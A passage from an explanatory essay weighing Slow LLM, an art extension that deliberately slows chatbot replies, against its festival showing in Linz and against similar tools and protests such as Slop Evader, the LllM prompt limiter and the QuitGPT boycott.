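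According to the review's subheading, "people are actually using it". With three Firefox users, that is literally true, but the article gives no figures and describes only one user, who had stopped. Caswell herself didn't expect Slow LLM to go mainstream, because most people don't want AI to be harder to use and the whole industry is trying to make it faster and smoother.

She saw Slow LLM as part of a "quiet shift" in which some people are starting to question how much they rely on AI. Her evidence was Slow LLM itself and QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT. They show that some people are unhappy enough to build a tool or start a campaign, but not how many others have joined them.

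### The festival in Linz

Lavigne spoke about both Slow LLM and Slow Hot Computer at Art Meets Radical Openness (AMRO) in May 2026, but only Slow Hot Computer was in the exhibition. AMRO's *From the Ashes of the Burnout Machines* (2026) lists it among the works shown at Galerie MAERZ in Linz from 13 to 16 May.

The curators applied the exhibition's theme, burnout, to the environment and society as well as to tired individuals. Bevilacqua and colleagues write that Slow Hot Computer makes people notice the energy behind everyday computing, and treat the overheating machine as a metaphor for exhaustion. They don't discuss Slow LLM, and this reading wouldn't suit it. A visitor to Slow Hot Computer can feel the laptop getting warm, whereas Slow LLM leaves the laptop cool and the data centre doing the same work as before.

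Mario Santamaría's *A Deer in the Wide Web*, another work in the exhibition, has more in common with the network version of Slow LLM. Santamaría redirects and slows data so that people notice how far it travels and the infrastructure that carries it. Lavigne's network version also sends data on a detour, but the people waiting don't know about it, so they learn nothing about the infrastructure unless somebody tells them.

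The curators end by linking several of the works to "conviviality", an idea from the social critic Ivan Illich. A convivial tool helps people act independently and creatively instead of making them dependent on it. Lavigne worries that chatbots create this kind of dependence, but Slow LLM makes them less pleasant to use without offering a convivial tool in their place. Its users have to fall back on whatever they had before, such as a pencil or a knowledgeable friend.

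The invitation to Linz is a sign that people who know this kind of art take Lavigne seriously. It is weaker evidence of what the public thought, because the curators chose the work themselves and their essay doesn't report visitors' reactions. Many people who attend such festivals were also probably already suspicious of big technology companies.

### Other ways to resist

Slow LLM asks people to put up with a worse chatbot. Other tools and protests ask them to give up something else.

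Tega Brain, who often works with Lavigne, made a browser tool called Slop Evader for people who are tired of "slop", the low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. 404 Media's *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022* explains that the tool leaves out search results from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users don't have to wait, but along with the slop they lose everything that people have written since then, including anything about Slow LLM.

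Brain's tool also addresses a different problem. It protects people from reading what others have made with AI, which Slow LLM doesn't do, but unlike Slow LLM, it doesn't get in their way when they ask ChatGPT to write their essays.

LllM, short for "Less LLM", is closer to Lavigne's concern. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, the extension limits people to a few prompts a day on each AI site, two by default, and disables the input box once they run out. Answers still arrive at full speed, but users have to decide which questions are worth asking. The developer hopes that each message will become "a conscious choice instead of a reflex".

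The chess experiment described earlier gives some reason to think that limiting help can protect learning, and there is no comparable evidence for slow answers. But a prompt budget counts every prompt the same, so a student with two left might save them for a whole essay and look up the train times elsewhere. That would cut out the harmless questions and keep the ones that replace practice. Slow LLM avoids this problem because the essay takes longest. The budget also applies to each site separately, so a person who uses three of the supported chatbots gets six prompts a day.

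LllM had a perfect score on the Chrome Web Store, based on one rating, and Slow LLM had three users on Firefox. We can't tell much from these figures about how many people have tried either extension, but neither appears to be widely used.

The QuitGPT boycott requires more of people than Slow LLM does, because they have to stop using ChatGPT. Canceled subscriptions put pressure on OpenAI by reducing its revenue. But boycotters can switch to Claude and give it just as much of their work, so the boycott affects their own skills only if they don't replace ChatGPT with another chatbot.

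Any effect of the boycott on OpenAI is hard to see in the company's totals, since its paying customers appear to have roughly doubled between February and early December 2026. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the boycott.

A website called Your AI Slop Bores Me reportedly drew 25 million visitors, probably far more people than Slow LLM reached. The comparison isn't fair, because visiting a website takes only a click, while an extension like Lavigne's worsens something people use every day. Millions of people may enjoy a joke about AI without wanting it to become any less convenient.

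People who worry about AI may also see no point in slowing down only their own chatbot, because that wouldn't change what everyone else does. They could support new laws or restrictions on AI companies and still want quick answers, just as drivers who think their city has too much traffic might vote for a new tram line without driving more slowly themselves.

### Judging it as a tool and as an artwork

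Slow LLM has not caught on as a tool, and the number of installations is a poor measure of whether it works for the few people who use it. Someone who gives up chatbots altogether may delete the extension because they no longer need it, and a person who keeps it for a year may be chatting on their phone the whole time. The number of messages people send, on all their devices, would be a much better measure. Nobody appears to have published such figures for Slow LLM's users, so the available evidence is Caswell's account of a single trial.

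The extension can succeed as an artwork with people who never install it. Someone who reads the mock commercial, laughs, and then remembers asking ChatGPT to word a birthday message to their mother has had the thought Lavigne hoped for. By this standard, the readers of the press stories matter more than the three Firefox users. There must be many more of these readers, but we can't tell from the stories what they thought or whether they were still thinking about it the next day.

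This standard can also be too easy to meet. Almost any article about AI might make someone think "a little bit more" about chatbots, so Slow LLM ought to do better than a plain warning that chatbots may erode skills. It might, because people are more likely to remember a joke and pass it on, though a joke also lets them laugh at a worry and then forget about it.

On the website, Lavigne tells people to install the extension today, and in the interview he says he hopes to make them think, so the project can be judged on both. If he had only wanted to make people think, he could have published the commercial without the software. Because the extension works, Caswell could get annoyed by a slow chatbot instead of just reading about one, and her annoyance is the best evidence so far that the idea has any effect on a user.
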